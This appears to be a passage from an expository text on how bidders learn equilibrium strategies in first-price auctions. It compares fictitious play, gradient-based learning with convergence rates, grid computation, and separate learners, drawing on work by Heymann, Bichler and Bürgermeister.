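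In the example, a high-value bidder who bids 0.1 now always gets an expected payoff of 0.6. Bidding 0.2 is equally good if high-value rivals bid 0.1 with probability 1/4, and so is bidding 0.3 if they bid 0.1 or 0.2 with total probability 4/7. The equilibrium probabilities of bidding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are therefore 1/4, 9/28 and 3/7, and fictitious play converges to them. If both bidders use this strategy in the original auction, where a coin toss settles ties, a high-value bidder could gain only about 0.005 by always bidding 0.3 instead.

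Heymann proves convergence under this rule for two bidders with any finite sets of values and bids, if they always bid less than their value. Without this condition, two bidders who could bid only 0 or 1 for an object worth 1/2 might both bid 1 forever. They would tie every time and get nothing, and either would still get nothing by switching to 0.

In the original auction, no bidder can gain more than half the highest value times the largest probability of any single bid. This bound is small if bids are well spread out, but it can be much too pessimistic. In the example, it is 1/3, because all the low-value bidders bid 0. Heymann also reports earlier experiments in which the changed rule led to approximate equilibria even when the bidders' values were correlated, a case the proof doesn't cover.

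### Learning by small steps

A bidder in fictitious play can jump straight from 0.3 to 0.1. Bichler and colleagues study bidders who instead change their bids a little at a time, in whichever direction raises their interim payoff. Values have a continuous distribution, any bid is possible, and all bidders share one bidding rule. Let α(t, v) be the bid that this rule gives for value v at time t. With two bidders and uniform values, the rule changes according to

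∂α/∂t = −v + (v − α)/(∂α/∂v).

The right side is the derivative of the interim payoff, which we set to zero earlier to find the equilibrium bid, α = v/2.

To see whether bidders get there, let y = α − v/2 be the error in the bid. Substituting into the equation gives

∂y/∂t + (v/(∂α/∂v)) ∂y/∂v = −y/(∂α/∂v).

The term with ∂y/∂v, called transport, moves errors from bidders with lower values to bidders with higher ones. The right side, called damping, pulls every error towards zero. At the value where the error is largest, ∂y/∂v = 0, so only damping acts and the largest error shrinks.

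If everyone starts by bidding zero, for example, then at any later time t everyone bids the same fraction k of their value, where t = −k/2 − ln(1 − 2k)/4. The fraction reaches 0.25 at t = 0.05, 0.4 at t = 0.2 and 0.49 at t = 0.73.

Other measures of error can rise along the way. Suppose bids rise from 0 to 0.4 as values go from 0 to 1/2, and then to 0.5 as values go to 1. The largest error is 0.15, at v = 1/2, and it starts to fall immediately, but the average squared error starts to rise because transport spreads errors among high-value bidders faster than damping removes them. Standard convergence proofs rely on the squared error, so they don't work for this auction. Bichler and colleagues use the largest error instead, and prove that it falls to zero from any continuous starting rule under which bids never fall as values rise and always lie between zero and the bidder's value.

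Convergence is much slower with more bidders. If f₋ is the lowest density of values, the largest error falls at least as fast as e^(−f₋t) with two bidders, and as a multiple of t^(−1/(n−2)) with n ≥ 3. For uniform values, the guarantees are:

| Bidders | Largest error is at most | Time until this is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | e^(−t) | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/(1 + t) | 99 |
| 5 | (1 + 3t)^(−1/3) | 333,333 |

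Bichler and colleagues show that convergence is this slow from some starting rules, apart from constant factors. With many rivals, bidders with low values almost never win, so changing their bids barely affects their payoffs and they learn little from it.

The theorem covers what Bichler and colleagues call Möbius pricing games. These include auctions of several identical units to bidders who each want one, auctions of ranked advertising slots, and price competition between firms when demand doesn't depend on the price. In these games, the direct cost of bidding more aggressively doesn't depend on the current bid, and the gain from just winning changes linearly with the bid. The class excludes games with risk-averse bidders, all-pay contests, and price competition when demand varies with price.

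Even within the class, the process can settle on a rule that isn't an equilibrium, because it only tests small changes in each bid. Bichler and colleagues construct a family of games with a parameter θ that has no effect on the learning process. The rule it settles on is an equilibrium if θ ≤ 27/16, but for larger θ one type could gain by changing its bid a lot. This can't happen in a first-price auction, as we saw by checking every possible bid.

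### Computing the equilibrium on a grid

To run this process on a computer, Bichler and colleagues track a finite list of types and estimate the slope of the bidding rule from the difference between neighbouring bids. They set a minimum slope because the equation divides by the slope, which would be zero if two neighbouring bids were equal. For two bidders with uniform values, about 9,100 rounds are guaranteed to bring every bid on the grid within 0.01 of the equilibrium. For three bidders, the same guarantee requires about 1.5 billion rounds, although the method may be much faster in practice.

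If the computer estimates payoffs from random samples, the bids still converge with probability 1 as long as the estimates are unbiased with bounded variance and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. On a fixed grid, the bids converge to an approximation of the equilibrium, and the approximation improves as the grid gets finer and the minimum slope gets smaller.

### What if each player learns separately?

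Heymann, like Bichler and colleagues, assumes that all bidders share one strategy throughout. This assumption is reasonable for a computer program searching for a symmetric equilibrium, but real players may start with different rules, learn at different speeds or draw different conclusions from chance events.

The two-player joining game with v(x) = 1 − x shows why this matters. Suppose the players join with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and each gradually adjusts towards a best response to the other. Then p₁ and p₂ both change at the rate 1 − p₁ − p₂, so their sum approaches 1 and their difference stays constant. Players who start at 0.9 and 0.3 end up at 0.8 and 0.2, one of the asymmetric equilibria we found earlier. If they had shared a rule, they would have reached the symmetric one.

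The first-price auction has no asymmetric equilibrium for bidders to settle on, but that doesn't prove they will reach the symmetric one. Bichler and colleagues leave this question open. Their proof compares one shared rule with the equilibrium, whereas separate learners would each respond to the slopes of the others' rules, which might all differ.

### Why do bidders converge in one auction and cycle in the other?

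Heymann's cycle doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because the two models differ in several ways:

| | Heymann | Bichler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Two | A continuous range |
| Bids | Four | Any amount in a range |
| How bidders adjust | Best response to average past bids | Small changes to the current bid |
| Equilibrium | Mixed | Pure and increasing |
| Ties in equilibrium | Common | Probability zero |

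In Heymann's auction, all high-value bidders have the same payoffs, so they switch together when the best bid changes. With a continuous range of values, bidders with different values can make different bids, and none of them has to randomize. Heymann's second theorem shows that bidders converge even if they jump to a best response on a coarse grid, as long as tied bidders get nothing.

*Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) studies a case between these two. Values and bids lie on a finite grid, as in Heymann's auction, but bidders adjust in small steps. Each has a separate mixed strategy and moves probability towards bids with higher expected payoffs.

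Bürgermeister and colleagues prove that if one averages the joint distribution of values and bids over time, every limit of these averages is what they call a Bayesian semicoarse correlated equilibrium. In such a distribution, no player can gain by shifting probability between bids in the limited ways that a gradient step allows. The set of these distributions contains every equilibrium of the game on the grid and lies inside the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria, which earlier theories of learning predict and which can include outcomes far from equilibrium. They don't prove that the bids themselves settle down.

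For two bidders with F(v) = v², the equilibrium with continuous bids is 2v/3. Bürgermeister and colleagues compute how far a distribution in their set can be from this rule. On a grid with steps of 1/ξ, the largest average squared distance is roughly 1/(10ξ). With steps of 0.05, the root-mean-square difference between bids and the equilibrium can therefore reach about 0.07. The largest distance shrinks as the grid gets finer, although the larger set doesn't always shrink for distributions like this one.

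This is numerical evidence rather than a proof, and the computation becomes hard with steps much smaller than 1/30. The set shrinks slowly when nearly all bidders have similar values or when high values are much more common than low ones. The theorem about averages assumes that bidders know their exact expected payoffs, but bidders in a real auction would have to estimate them from the results of past auctions.
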